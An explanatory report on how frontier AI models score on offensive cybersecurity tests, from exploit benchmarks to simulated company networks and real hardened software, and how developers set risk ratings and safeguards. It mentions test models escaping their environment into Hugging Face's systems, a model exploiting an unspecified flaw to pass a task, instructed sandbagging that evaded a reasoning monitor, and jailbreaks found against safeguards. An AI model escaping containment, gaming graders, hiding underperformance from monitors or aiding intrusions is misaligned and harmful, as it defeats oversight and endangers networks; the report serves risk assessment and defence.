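|---|---|---|---|---|
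| *ExploitBench* | The original 41 V8 flaws | 100% | 78.5% | Average share of the 16 capabilities |
| *ExploitBench* (June–August 2026) | 20 V8 flaws that became public in those months | 39.0% | 5.5% | Arbitrary code execution |
| *ExploitGym*, version 1 | 869 flaws | 42.4% | 30.3% | Arbitrary code execution through the specified flaw |

Astra's average score was perfect, which requires full credit on every task, so it must have run its own code in all 41 *ExploitBench* tasks, in at least one of five attempts at each. It did so even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tested. Four months earlier, the best model had done this on 18 flaws in three attempts.

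OpenAI built the June–August set because it suspected that the original test had leaked into Astra's training data. The set contains 20 high-severity flaws from 13 Chrome releases, all made public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. The model has to exploit each flaw in both V8 and the official browser. OpenAI acknowledges that Sol's 5.5% is too low because Sol often ran into the 300-round limit. With fewer limits, Sol scored 11.5%, which reduces Astra's lead from about seven times Sol's score to a little over three times.

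The third score comes from a revised version of *ExploitGym* with 29 fewer cases than the original. It covers 502 ordinary programs, 181 V8 flaws and 186 kernel flaws, and keeps the test environment offline throughout. That is a sensible precaution, because in July 2026 OpenAI models taking the test broke out of their environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Epoch AI argues that scores on *ExploitGym* and *ExploitBench* had already shown that models could carry out such an attack.

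Astra's score of 42.4% is about 368 cases. The models in the May experiments, including those given six hours per case, solved 239 between them, so Astra solved well over 100 cases that no model had solved in May. Anthropic's best model in OpenAI's table scored 30.4%, about the same as Sol.

*ExploitGym* scores from different months are hard to compare, however. In May, GPT-5.5 exploited 120 of the 898 original cases, or 13%. A month later, the news site TestingCatalog reported a score of 25.95% for the same model, equivalent to 233 of 898. More time or a different way of counting could explain the increase. The site also reported 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for vetted defenders. That is well above Sol's score and three points below Astra's, but such a small gap between results from different set-ups is weak evidence that Astra is better at exploitation than a specialised model from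 June.

### Memorised answers or harder cases

Some of Astra's drop from 100% to 39.0% comes from the scoring, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that Astra had memorised the answers to the older flaws. The 100% counts the best of five attempts, while the 39.0% is presumably an average over attempts, since 39.0% of 20 flaws is 7.8, which isn't a whole number. If every attempt had an independent 39% chance of success, Astra would succeed at least once in five attempts 92% of the time. Astra probably fails on some flaws every time, so its best-of-five score would be between 39% and 92%. OpenAI has not published that score, which would be the fair comparison with 100%.

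Memorisation seems to explain part of the remaining gap. OpenAI warns that exposure to historical flaws may have inflated the 100%. In one task, Astra received the description and fix for the flaw CVE-2023-6702 but failed to exploit it. It then recalled a different published flaw in the same old version of V8, CVE-2024-0517, and used that one to run its own code, which still counted as a success.

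Lee and Brumley had argued before Astra's release that their grader doesn't reward memorisation, because an exploit copied word for word fails when the memory layout changes. They saw models use general techniques from their training, as human experts do. They found no sign of wholesale copying but did not claim to have ruled it out. Astra's example shows a gap in their argument, because a model can remember which flaw to use and roughly how, then write a new exploit that works under any layout.

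The same flaw also provides some of the best evidence that models do more than remember. According to Cheng and colleagues, Mythos Preview exploited CVE-2023-6702 almost every time, whereas the public exploits for it worked only some of the time. Mythos Preview used an approach that Lee had once discussed privately with the developer of an earlier exploit, and that they had dismissed as too complex. No public information described the approach, so Mythos Preview can't have copied it.

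The newer flaws are also probably harder, for reasons unrelated to memory. OpenAI chose them for their severity and says that some may not allow code execution under the test's conditions, in which case no model could score 100%. The task also requires exploiting the specified flaw in the official browser, so finding an easier flaw should not help, whereas Astra got full marks on the original set by using another flaw.

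The published results can't show how much each explanation contributes, because a flaw that somebody has already exploited is both certain to be exploitable and more likely to have a public write-up that a model can learn from. Testing Astra on old flaws that are known to be exploitable but have no public exploit would help to separate the two explanations, as would reporting its best-of-five score on the newer set.

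Memorisation can't account for everything Astra did. On the June–August set, it found and used two previously unreported flaws. OpenAI also tested it on 22 pieces of software similar to those in its internal systems, where all but one of the flaws were unknown to the public. Astra exploited 10 and Sol exploited one. The gap between the two models was wider than on the original *ExploitBench*, even though they could have memorised almost none of these flaws. OpenAI ran and scored these tests itself, but the results agree with the expert assessments behind its decision to rate Astra "Critical" for cyber risk.

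*ExploitGym* is also less exposed to memorisation than the original *ExploitBench*, because most of its cases have no complete public exploit. Astra's scores of about 40% on *ExploitGym* and on the newer V8 flaws therefore indicate its skill better than its 100% on the original *ExploitBench*. The two lower scores aren't directly comparable, because *ExploitGym*'s standard setting turns the main defences off.

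Someone whose browser is two years out of date is equally exposed whether the model remembered an exploit or invented it. But a model adds less to an attacker's abilities when a working exploit is already public, because it mostly saves the attacker the trouble of finding and adapting it. Astra's 39.0% success rate at turning newly published fixes into exploits is more worrying for people who update their browsers a few weeks late, because they depend on attackers needing time to do this.

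## Tests on simulated company networks

An exploit that runs code gives an attacker control of one program or machine. The customer records, research files or backups they want are often elsewhere, so serious attacks on companies usually continue well after the first break-in. A cyber range, which is a simulated network, tests whether a model can carry an attack through to the end.

### How a range links the attack categories

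Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a consultancy's report on AI attackers, divides an intrusion into seven stages. The attacker scouts the target, gets in, secures a foothold, steals credentials, gains higher privileges, moves to other machines and finally reaches the objective, which is typically control of the whole network. Some of these stages match categories from the web tests. For example, remote command execution is a common way in, and a webshell can maintain the foothold. But the web tests mostly leave out credential theft and movement between machines, which connect the other stages.

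Suppose the online shop belongs to a larger company. An intruder who can run commands on the shop's web server finds a password there that also works on a file server. On the file server they gain administrator rights and use them to collect the login of a technician who manages the company's backups. Each step depends on what the previous one produced, though none needs a sophisticated exploit, and the intruder has to notice which of several hundred files contains the useful password. A simulated network therefore also tests whether an agent can pursue a plan for hours and recover from dead ends.

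### Why high scores on separate steps may not add up to an attack

Suppose an attack has 32 steps, a model completes each one 95% of the time, and a single failure ends the attack. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all of them is:

0.95³² ≈ 0.19

The model would finish about 19% of its attacks. To finish 90%, it would have to succeed at each step 99.7% of the time.

This calculation assumes only one try at each step, but an agent in a range can normally try again, and even one retry per step makes a large difference.

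| Success rate on each step | All 32 steps, no retries | All 32 steps, one retry allowed at each |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 72% |
| 95% | 19% | 92% |
| 99% | 72% | Over 99% |

Alternative routes also raise the model's chance of success. If the network had two routes with no steps in common, each with a 19% chance of success, the model would complete at least one 34% of the time. Real routes often share some steps, which would reduce the gain.

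However, retries only help when the failure was partly bad luck. An agent that doesn't understand how to get past a particular control will probably fail the tenth time for the same reason as the first. Suppose a model always completes 31 of the 32 steps but completes the other in only 10% of runs, no matter how many times it retries. Its average score per step is 97%, but it finishes only 10% of its attacks. A new version that always completes the hard step will finish every attack, although its average score per step rises by only three percentage points. Completion rates on a range can therefore rise sharply while scores on separate tasks barely change.

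*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that Claude Mythos Preview solved six separate cyber tasks in every attempt, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI estimates that each of these tasks would take a human expert at least eight hours. The model was less reliable on AISI's two ranges, finishing one in 6 of 10 attempts and the other in 3 of 10, even though the token limit was 40 times as high.

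The contrast is even greater for OpenAI's models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports average success rates of 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 100% for GPT-6 Astra on separate network attack tasks. On AISI's hardest range, Astra succeeded in every completed run, while Sol never succeeded. The comparison is loose because Irregular's tasks are not the steps of AISI's range, but Irregular's scores alone would make the two models look nearly equal.

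### The Last Ones

The Last Ones is AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The attack takes 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over completely, across about 20 machines in four sections. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The designers deliberately left a route for the attacker to find.

Until April 2026, no model had completed the whole attack. The table shows the results since then, with 10 attempts per model and a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.

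| Model | Complete attacks | Average steps reached |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | Not given |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not given |
| Leading US models, as reported in July 2026 | 6 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 17 |

Ten attempts are too few to rank models that score close together. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap as large as 3 successes against 6 could appear about a quarter of the time. The later version's results on a second range are better evidence that it had improved.

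The average number of steps completed suggests that a few hard steps late in the attack cause a large share of the failures, though this is tentative because there were so few runs. The first version of Mythos Preview finished 30% of its attacks. If all 32 steps were equally hard and one failure ended the run, a model with that success rate would complete about 18 steps on average, but Mythos Preview averaged 22. Kimi K3 finished 10% and averaged 17 steps, compared with about 12 under the same assumptions. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that step counts alone can't show why a model stalls. It may lack the skill for that step, or it may have lost track of a long plan.

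The AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached the limit of 100 million tokens, so a higher limit would probably have raised its completion rate.

Kimi K3's single success may matter more than its low rank, because anyone who has the model's weights can run it as often as they like without the developer seeing. If its true success rate is 10%, an attacker who can make 22 independent attempts unnoticed has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. Moonshot released the model in July, a little over three months after AISI reported the first completion by any model. Kimi K3 was still far less reliable than the leading models, which completed 28.5 steps on average, according to CAISI and AISI.

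GLM-5.2, the leading open-weight model until then, reached step 11 on average. AISI found that it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released less than seven months earlier. A full-length run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and roughly $85 with Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost only $1.19, but it did worse than an older and weaker Claude model.

### Cooling Tower

AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, concerns operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The Decoder describes it as a simulation of an industrial control system. An attacker who takes over such a system may be able to stop or damage machinery.

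The first version of Mythos Preview failed to complete the range. This was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the office part of the network and never properly attempted the industrial part. Reporting only the final outcome could easily have led to the wrong conclusion. The later version was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, which showed that it could get through the industrial part.

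Both ranges were undefended, and AISI warned in April that such ranges would soon be too easy to separate the strongest models.

### Zero Energy

AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulation of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's authority on computer security, helped review its design. According to the institute's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the simulation is meant to test whether a model can find and exploit an attack path that nobody planted.

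The network has separate corporate, management and research sections. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that its defences include software that monitors each machine for malicious activity, a dedicated computer for administrators' work, and signed or encrypted traffic between machines. The agents had to gain administrative control of the Windows machines in the research section. AISI gave them this goal but no guidance on how to reach it.

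| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An infrastructure fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run early. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9 notes that some news coverage compared those five hours with the five months people had spent building the range. That comparison doesn't show how long a human attacker would need.

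Sol's zero may be partly due to the test conditions, since AISI says Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. But it is hard to attribute the whole difference to budget, because GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73 million tokens, less than the limit AISI set for The Last Ones.

The two Astra models also worked in ways AISI had not seen before in its ranges. They formed hypotheses about how the defended services behaved, tested them with experiments, combined what they had learned from several systems, and built or repaired their own tools. This is worrying for defenders because fixing a network's known weak points does less to stop an attacker that can look for unknown ones. None of the attack categories in the web tests measures this ability directly.

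AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to last much longer (reported in Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI calls Zero Energy significantly harder than The Last Ones but can't say by how much.

### What made Zero Energy easier or harder than a real network

The most important limitation is that AISI switched off the models' safeguards, so the $168 is the cost of running a version that the public can't buy. OpenAI offers a more permissive version only to approved security users and monitors how they use it. The figure would better reflect an attacker's costs if the attacker stole the model, got round its safeguards, or had an open-weight model of similar ability.

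A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, but no login credentials, so they started roughly where an attacker would be after an initial break-in. The result is therefore poor evidence that the models could have broken in from outside. The error matters less for comparisons with The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, where the attacker starts inside by design. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range.

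Some defences were weaker than they could have been. AISI turned off a set of Windows protections, including one that shields login credentials, because they worked badly with the simulated machines. Attackers usually move through a network with stolen credentials, so this may have removed a real obstacle. The software updates dated from before September 2026, so they were at least two months old when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. A well-run company would have newer updates, though many real companies are further behind.

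Zero Energy is also smaller than most company networks, and it has no cloud systems, real users or forgotten old machines like those that accumulate in a large firm. A bigger network takes longer to explore but offers more ways in, and employees can be tricked into giving up their passwords. Unlike a real attacker, the agents had no internet access. A better harness, a larger budget or a skilled person steering the model could also have improved the results, and AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker. The institute calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", which is fair as a description of the models' abilities but not as a minimum success rate against real companies, which have defences that the range lacked.

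### What 12 successes out of 12 can establish

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, so it is reliable on this particular network. A model with a true success rate of 78% would do the same about 5% of the time, so Astra's true rate is probably higher. Its success rates for one attempt and for repeated attempts are both 100%, whereas the two rates differed widely for earlier models.

The result is much weaker evidence about other networks, because AISI repeated the test on the same one. If the model could always break into half of all comparable networks and never into the other half, there would be a 50% chance that AISI had built one from the vulnerable half, and the model would then have scored 12 out of 12. Runs on ten different networks would reduce this uncertainty, which another hundred runs on Zero Energy would leave unchanged. The setup error shows how a single weakness can affect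 every run.

Experts designed Zero Energy to resist attack and reviewed it for weaknesses, so the result probably also applies to many small networks of the same kind with poorer security. It applies less well to companies that keep most of their systems in the cloud, and Zorz quotes AISI as saying that a network with no cloud systems is unusual today.

The result is compatible with Irregular's finding that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, because "hardened" has no agreed threshold and a network with some protections turned off may not meet Irregular's standard. AISI has shown that a model can get through a carefully designed network on its own when nobody is there to stop it. The institute, which in April reported the first completion of a much easier range, considers this evidence of a rapid advance.

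### The effect of absent defenders

None of the three ranges had people watching for intruders. Zero Energy ran automatic protection on its machines, but no security team, human or AI, investigated alerts or cut off the attacker.

Retrying failed steps makes a multi-step attack more likely to succeed on an unwatched network, but if defenders were present, each retry would also add to the risk of detection. Suppose every action had a 3% chance of triggering an alert that led a security team to end the attack. An agent that needed 32 actions would finish undetected 38% of the time, even if it made no mistakes. If it needed two tries at every step, that figure would fall to 14%.

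The 3% is an assumption, and nobody has published the real figure for these models. Tests by Irregular suggest that stealth has improved less than other skills. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 52% of Irregular's evasion tasks and Sol on 51%, while Astra was well ahead of Sol at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Agents also set off decoy systems in *AgentCyberRange*. But AISI didn't penalise agents for triggering alerts in its ranges, so they had no incentive to avoid triggering them. A model with information that defenders were watching might act more carefully and more slowly.

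The median time of 15.4 hours gives a team that works around the clock a reasonable chance to respond. The fastest run would fit into a single night, when many companies have nobody on duty.

Companies could in principle have AI systems monitor their networks. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports a warning from Dave Chismon, a technology chief at the NCSC, that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. He expects AI-enabled attacks to grow as automated defences struggle to keep up. A range with an AI defender would therefore need to reflect the limits that real companies place on such systems, because a defender that could disconnect any machine at any moment would make most businesses look safer than they are.

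### The National Cyber Security Centre's reading

On the day AISI published its results, the NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which states that the progress of frontier models changes the risk calculation for all organisations. *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), an article by the news desk of the IT company KBY Technologies, quotes the agency's more specific judgements.

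The NCSC thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some UK company networks, particularly those that don't meet official security standards such as Cyber Essentials, a government-backed scheme of basic protections. It says such attacks would probably be detectable. It does not treat the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

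This reading fits the evidence well. The claim about weaker networks doesn't depend on the disputed details of Zero Energy, because several models had already completed The Last Ones. The agency gives no figure for the proportion, and one couldn't be estimated from results on three simulated networks. Detection also helps only if the company responds before the attack is over, and an attack could finish overnight, before anyone reads the alert.

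The NCSC considers any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier probably out of date. Its advice is mostly familiar. It says organisations should remove systems from the internet if they don't need to be there, retire those that can't be updated, and keep tested backups. The main change is that it wants organisations to install updates on internet-facing systems within hours instead of days.

It also expects comparable abilities to reach open-weight models during 2027. AISI measured a lag of four to seven months, which would put their arrival between March and June, counting from GPT-6.2 Astra's launch in mid-November. The estimate assumes that open developers can match the recent jumps as quickly as they matched earlier, smaller ones, and AISI cautions that its measurements don't predict this. If they can, the safeguards that AISI switched off for its test will no longer limit who can use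 a model of this ability.

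## Tests on real, defended systems and the risk levels tied to them

Some tests use a current phone, browser or database instead of a simulated network, which contains only what its designers put there. The testers plant no flaw and specify only the outcome the agent must reach, so nobody knows beforehand whether a way in exists. In September 2026, OpenAI used results from such tests to support its first "Critical" cyber rating, which it gave to GPT-6 Astra.

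### How FrontierCyber works

Irregular built *FrontierCyber* to make attacks on real systems repeatable enough to compare models. Each challenge gives every model the same environment, objective and configuration, but lets the agent choose its own route. The environment is the system under attack, such as a physical phone, a router, a database or an image-processing program. The objective is a security outcome, such as reading a file or gaining more privileges. The configuration sets the agent's starting point, tools, login details, information and budget.

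In one challenge, the agent starts from an ordinary phone app with no special permissions and must get a file from the Downloads folder. In a much harder one, the agent can at first only send the phone a text message, and it must gain access that survives a restart.

The agent proves success by finding a hidden flag. In a test on the online shop, the flag could be a random string in a customer's record. Irregular also plants markers that reveal partial success. For example, it installs an app with a unique name on a phone. A browser has no legitimate way to learn which apps a phone has, so if a model with only browser access mentions that name in its reasoning, it has probably found an unknown flaw, even if it never reaches the objective.

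Tests built from known flaws come with some idea of how hard each flaw is to exploit, but Irregular has to estimate difficulty before any model runs. It considers factors such as the programming language, how closely researchers have already examined the software, the strength of its defences and the likely number of steps. It sorts the challenges into Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite bands, then checks its estimates against the models' results.

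Real software also changes from week to week, so Irregular runs each comparison on a dated snapshot that keeps the challenges, software versions and scoring rules constant. The difficulty can still change, because a zero-day challenge becomes a one-day challenge as soon as somebody publishes the flaw. For this reason, Irregular says a June run of one model and a September run of another aren't comparable, even on the same snapshot.

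### What is gained and lost

The main advantage of tests on real systems is that a model can't succeed by remembering a flaw if nobody has published it. These tests also measure whether a model can find a flaw, whereas *ExploitBench* and *ExploitGym* point the model to one. A success also matters outside the test, since a flaw in a current version of a popular database probably affects many of the organisations that run it.

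However, failures are harder to interpret. As in *ExploitGym*, a failed task may have been impossible, here because the software has no flaw that would allow the attack. Irregular therefore judges a model by its results across the whole suite, not by any single challenge.

Outsiders also can't check the successes for some time, because Irregular withholds the details while the software's makers work on a fix. Once the flaw is public, the challenge no longer tests whether a model can discover it.

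The total score also needs careful interpretation. Some challenges use old versions with known vulnerabilities, so solving one doesn't necessarily mean finding a zero-day. The suite also pairs the same kinds of system with different objectives, so a model could presumably solve several challenges by exploiting a single serious flaw.

### Irregular's results for GPT-6 Astra

Irregular ran GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same snapshot of 226 challenges.

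| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (7 challenges) | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 | 15% (34 solved) | 38% (86 solved) |

Astra solved two and a half times as many challenges as Sol, which is strong evidence of a real improvement. The difficulty bands look much less reliable, because Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. It may be hard to predict how difficult an undiscovered flaw will be to find.

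The Elite band has only seven challenges, so a model that could solve 35% of such challenges would still have about a 5% chance of solving none. Astra and Sol both solved none. If Elite challenges were no harder than Hard ones, Astra would have had about a 3% chance of that result, so they probably are harder for it. Sol would have had a 27% chance, so its zero is very weak evidence that they are harder for Sol.

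Irregular describes three of the zero-days that Astra found and exploited. The most serious let Astra run code with the database server's rights on a widely used open-source database system, including the latest version. An attacker who could reach such a server over a network could read its data and run commands on the machine. Another allowed code execution through a common browser's JavaScript engine. The third let a phone app that already had permission to read text messages change or delete them as well. That would matter to someone whose messages served as evidence, but a victim would first have to install the app and grant that permission.

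OpenAI adds a fourth outcome from the same tests, a flaw in a widely used cloud database system through which someone without an account could read and change any data. Irregular also estimated that each success cost about a third as much as with Sol, assuming the same price per token for both models.

The gap was also large on *CyScenarioBench*, Irregular's suite of ten long, multi-stage attacks. Astra's average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for Sol, and Astra solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once.

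### Kimi K3 on the same suites

Kimi K3 made some progress on the real targets in *FrontierCyber* but had no verified successes, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. It completed at least one *CyScenarioBench* scenario, which no open-weight model tested by Irregular had done before. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on that suite.

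The pattern suggests that open-weight models are catching up faster at carrying out long attacks than at finding new flaws in real software. But it comes from only one model, and the comparison of 0 with 86 is rough because the two *FrontierCyber* results may come from different snapshots.

### OpenAI's own tests on a browser and an operating system

OpenAI's own experts also tested Astra in a laboratory against widely deployed, hardened software, which broadly means software set up to resist attack, with the usual protections switched on. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research. Astra had the source code, standard research tools and web access, and could run up to 64 subagents, which are further agents working on parts of the task at the same time.

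In the browser test, Astra found several previously unknown vulnerabilities and built an exploit that escaped the browser's sandbox. OpenAI says the exploit ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a single file. The first version took 29 hours, but the experts then discovered that their copy of the browser lacked some of the official release's protections. They asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the official release, which took another 12 hours.

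These times are short partly because many agents could work in parallel. If all 64 subagents ran for the full 41 hours, they did about 2,600 hours of combined work.

In the operating system test, Astra went from an ordinary user account to root within 12 hours. This was a local attack, meaning the attacker must already be able to run programs on the machine. OpenAI's announcement of 1 September says that Astra combined several flaws, but the system card published two days later says that it used one.

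OpenAI describes several such evaluations but gives results for only these two targets. Readers can't calculate a success rate without knowing how many other targets Astra failed to break, but the results do show that such compromises are possible.

### Do the two findings conflict?

Irregular concluded that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets", while OpenAI reported complete compromises of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Socket, a software security company, warns in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* against conflating the two results because they come from separate evaluations. The set-ups differed in several important ways.

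| | OpenAI's expert-led tests | Irregular's *FrontierCyber* |
|---|---|---|
| Targets reported | One browser, one operating system | 226 challenges, some sharing a type of system |
| Internet access | Yes | No |
| Parallel agents | Up to 64 | Not published |
| Browser sandbox | On, and Astra escaped it | Off in the browser case described |
| Who ran the test | OpenAI | Irregular, working with OpenAI |

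The browser cases show the problem most clearly. Irregular had switched off the sandbox, so its browser wasn't fully hardened, and it says a complete attack would need a second exploit to escape the sandbox. OpenAI's browser had the sandbox on. Irregular's result therefore covers about half of the attack OpenAI reports, and the two tests may not have used the same browser.

Neither company has published a list of the protections a target needs to count as hardened, and OpenAI's experts realised only after Astra's first success that their browser lacked some of them. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* had also reported "clear limitations against hardened targets" for the earlier model. Irregular added the word "fully" for Astra, which may mean that Astra got past some defences that had stopped Sol, but Irregular doesn't explain the change.

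The two findings can both be true. Astra can sometimes break very well-defended software when it has source code, web access and many parallel agents, but it didn't do so in Irregular's more restricted tests.

OpenAI and Irregular both have interests in the outcome. OpenAI designed and judged its own tests, and a frightening result can be good publicity. But OpenAI also had to delay its release and restrict the product because of the finding, which makes exaggeration less likely. Irregular tested Astra in cooperation with OpenAI, which cited the results in its risk assessment. Irregular tested its own copy of Kimi K3 and names no client for that work.

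### How developers turn results into risk levels

Large AI developers publish documents that say which abilities would make a model dangerous enough to need stronger protection. OpenAI's, called the Preparedness Framework, has two main levels, High and Critical. A model meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it satisfies either of two conditions, according to OpenAI:

1. It can, without human intervention, find vulnerabilities and build working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems".
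2. Given only a high-level goal, it can devise new strategies for attacking hardened targets and carry them out from start to finish.

*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compares the thresholds of the Forum's member companies as of January 2026. Most are variations on two conditions: a model significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, or it carries out whole attacks by itself.

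| Threshold | How much the model does alone | How well defended the target is | Scale or harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Whole operations, or finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities | "Reasonably hardened", for whole operations | Removes bottlenecks that keep attacks small |
| OpenAI, Critical | Everything, or everything after a person sets the goal | Hardened | Many critical systems, under the first condition |
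| Anthropic | Automates attacks or significantly helps people carry them out | Not specified | Sophisticated and destructive attacks |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | No minimum | Not specified | High-impact attacks that add harm at severe scale |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | The whole attack | Follows best practice, such as installing every update | A company-sized network |

The same model could cross one company's threshold and not another's. Anthropic's definition refers to finding new chains of zero-day exploits but doesn't specify how well defended the target must be, so a model that OpenAI rates High might well meet it. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much extra harm to expect, which testing the model alone can't show. Meta's threshold is the closest to a test that an evaluator could build and check.

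None of these thresholds depends on which attack category a model achieved. A model that uses a published flaw to run commands on an out-of-date online shop has reached one of the most powerful outcomes in the web tests, but has shown little that would count towards OpenAI's Critical level. A model that could, unaided, read one protected file on each of many fully updated phones would be much closer to that level. OpenAI has retired *CVE-Bench*, which it had used to assess the High level.

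The Frontier Model Forum recommends basing decisions on several kinds of evidence, since a single test is unlikely to be conclusive. It also admits that nobody has established which combination is enough, what counts as "significant" help, or what security "best practice" means, which leaves developers a lot of discretion. The thresholds barely cover highly skilled groups such as state hacking units, although the report notes that these groups may be able to do the most harm.

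### Does Astra meet the Critical threshold?

On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out the Critical level for Astra, and it paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter security rules. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released the model two days later.

OpenAI's evidence includes the browser and operating system tests, Irregular's results, and scores on *ExploitBench*, *ExploitGym* and similar benchmarks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains the rating in terms close to the first condition, saying that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

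The published results support most of that. Astra found the flaws and built the exploits without expert guidance, and at least two of the targets were hardened by any ordinary standard. The word "many" has the least support. Irregular's successes add phones, databases and another browser case, but Irregular doesn't count any of them as fully hardened. It is also unclear what "all severity levels" requires.

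The second condition had less direct support in September. *CyScenarioBench* tests long attacks, but in scenarios that Irregular built. The UK AI Security Institute's later result on Zero Energy fits this condition better, although the range had no active defenders.

The Critical rating therefore seems justified as a precaution, although the public evidence doesn't prove that the model meets every part of the definition. Waiting for proof that it meets the requirement of "many" hardened systems would have meant releasing it with weaker protection. OpenAI also treats its evaluation results as a lower bound on the model's capability, since better tools or longer runs could reveal more.

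Another reason not to rely on low scores alone in future is that a model could deliberately underperform without being caught. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide it, a monitor reading its reasoning caught less than 11% of cases, compared with nearly all for Sol. Astra did this only when instructed, so its own results aren't in much doubt, but OpenAI says it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that did so of its own accord.

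### Access limits and safeguards

Under OpenAI's framework, a Critical model needs safeguards during development as well as after release. The company encrypted Astra's weights, isolated its test environments and monitored all its tool use. For the public version, it trained the model to refuse more requests and added classifiers that can block an answer while the model is writing it. Accounts that look risky get a stricter version, which refuses most requests that could be used for either attack or defence.

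Security professionals can apply to Daybreak, a scheme that relaxes some of these limits. Its main tier, Daybreak Blue, is for finding and fixing flaws. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes a second tier, Daybreak Red, which gives access to models trained specifically for authorised security testing. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a newer specialised model that the company has since launched and also makes available through Daybreak.

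OpenAI published how often Astra completes different kinds of request with and without Daybreak Blue.

| Type of request | Standard access | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Writing an exploit to prove that a flaw is real | 2.4% | 92% |
| Red-teaming (simulated attacks with the owner's permission) | 7.4% | 76.9% |
| Finding, analysing and fixing vulnerabilities | Not stated | 100% |
| A separate set of advanced cyber requests | Not stated | 3.5% |

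In these figures, an ordinary user who asks for an exploit almost never gets one, while a vetted user nearly always does. But even vetted users rarely get full help with the advanced requests.

The test behind the 2.4% used ordinary requests, and a determined criminal would try to disguise theirs, so the figure isn't the chance that such a criminal succeeds. The 91.5% refusal rate on cyber jailbreaks is more relevant. OpenAI measured it on the model alone, without the classifiers, so the complete system should block more. But the prompts came from programs designed to defeat earlier models, which makes Sol's 59% look worse by comparison. Half of the prompts came from a program that OpenAI hadn't used in Astra's training, so the result probably doesn't just reflect training against the same program.

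OpenAI also searched for jailbreaks automatically, using at least 200,000 hours of processing on specialised chips. Known jailbreaks produced no qualifying exploits on *ExploitBench*, but the search found new ones that got the model to help with exploit development, and OpenAI then took measures against them. Four outside firms found none that met OpenAI's severity criteria. This is encouraging, particularly because OpenAI's testers could see the model's reasoning and the internal safety rules, which an outside attacker can't. But the company expects some widely usable jailbreaks will always exist, and aims to make them slow and expensive to find.

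### How this changes the risk of misuse

The safeguards probably help most against unskilled attackers, who would have to find or buy a new jailbreak before getting any use out of Astra. A well-funded group can search patiently for jailbreaks, split an attack into harmless-looking requests across several accounts, or take over a vetted user's account. OpenAI lists all of these in its own threat analysis. It requires individual Daybreak Blue members to turn on stronger account security, which makes sense because stealing one of their accounts would give an attacker most of the exploit-writing ability that the standard version withholds.

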